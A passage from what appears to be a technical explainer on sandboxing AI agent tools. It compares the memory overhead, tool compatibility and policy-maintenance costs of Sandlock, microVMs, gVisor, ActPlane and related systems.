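Sandlock's Redis result doesn't measure the supervised network traffic described above, because the test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, which the kernel enforces almost entirely. Docker's results also vary with the workload. It handled fewer Redis requests but was as fast as an unsandboxed program in the test with short messages.

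### Memory

A tool that is waiting for the agent's next call uses almost no processor time but still occupies memory, which becomes a problem when many sandboxes run on one machine. If every container has the 2 GB limit suggested earlier for the patch checker, four containers that reach their limits will fill the memory of an 8 GB machine, though most containers will use less.

A microVM also needs memory for its own kernel. In 2020, Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker's memory overhead was less than 5 MB per microVM. That figure is now dated, and it covers only the virtual machine monitor. The guest kernel and the programs inside the microVM usually need much more.

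*TenonAgent* examined the effect of idle microVMs in November 2026, using hosts limited to 8, 12 and 16 GB of memory. Its system reclaims memory from microVMs waiting for a model and gives it to those running tools. This reduces the memory needed to give every agent its own kernel, but it adds a component to control when each microVM pauses and resumes.

Processes that share a kernel can share memory. Sandlock can load a program once and create many confined copies, which share the loaded memory until one of them changes it. Creating 1,000 copies took about 530 milliseconds on Wang and Zheng's workstation. This works for many runs of the same program, but not for unrelated tool servers.

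The way a sandbox counts memory can also make programs fail. Sandlock counts all the address space a program requests, including memory it never uses, and ends the program if the total exceeds the limit. A program that reserves much more than it needs may therefore fail while plenty of memory is free. Control groups avoid this problem, and Wang and Zheng consider them stronger against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

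### Programs that stop working

A fast sandbox is of little use if the tool fails inside it. Wang and Zheng ran unmodified `python3`, `make`, `node` and `pytest` under Sandlock after allowing access to temporary directories. These include the kinds of programs the patch checker starts. However, the test was small, and Wang and Zheng leave a systematic study for later.

*ClawLess* rates gVisor's compatibility as high, while Wang and Zheng say it can cause trouble for build tools that depend on subtle details of system calls. Neither tested a large sample of tools, so developers have to try the tools they need under gVisor, including their less common functions.

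Microvirtual machines run a real Linux kernel, so their difficulties tend to arise where the guest meets the host. Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes for Macs in October 2026:

- None of the five told programs in the sandbox when a file changed on the Mac. A test runner that waits for changes would miss the developer's edits.
- Two did not carry over file permissions, so a build script could lose its permission to run.
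- Three required the user to choose the forwarded network ports before startup, which is awkward when a tool picks its port while running.

Prasakis designed both SideKernel and the tests, so the total scores may favour SideKernel. A buyer can still use the individual failures to decide what to check.

### Writing and maintaining policies

Two of AgentBound's researchers each spent eight hours writing 24 manifests, or about 20 minutes per server. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests much more cheaply with language models. They spent $99.25 on two manifests for each of 296 servers, one using AgentBound's list of permissions and one using Android's, or about 17 cents per manifest. A manifest lists only general permissions, so someone still has to choose the directories and hosts for each project.

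ActPlane's rules are more specific. An agent translated 607 written instructions into rules in 34 minutes, at 2.8 cents each. Zheng and colleagues estimate that an engineer's time would cost about $11 per rule, but they calculated this from typical US pay and did not time anyone.

The 2.8 cents pays for the model's work but not for checking whether the rules are right. Even at one minute per rule, a person would need about ten hours to review all 607.

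Policies also change while an agent works. In a test with 21 coding tasks, an agent submitted 110 changes to ActPlane's rules, about five per task. These updates took little computing time, since a new rule reached the kernel in 26 microseconds on average. It is harder to decide what the rule should be and whether it still allows legitimate work.

Maintenance gets harder with more machines. At Maiti's company, different agents ran different versions of Node.js, and some machines had security settings that others lacked. A shared configuration makes such differences easier to avoid. Developers also sometimes needed temporary exceptions to the network rules to reach new destinations, and someone has to remove such exceptions afterwards.

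In Prasakis's informal survey, nine of the 26 current sandbox users had no significant difficulties. Among the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, and nine said the security benefit did not seem worth the effort.
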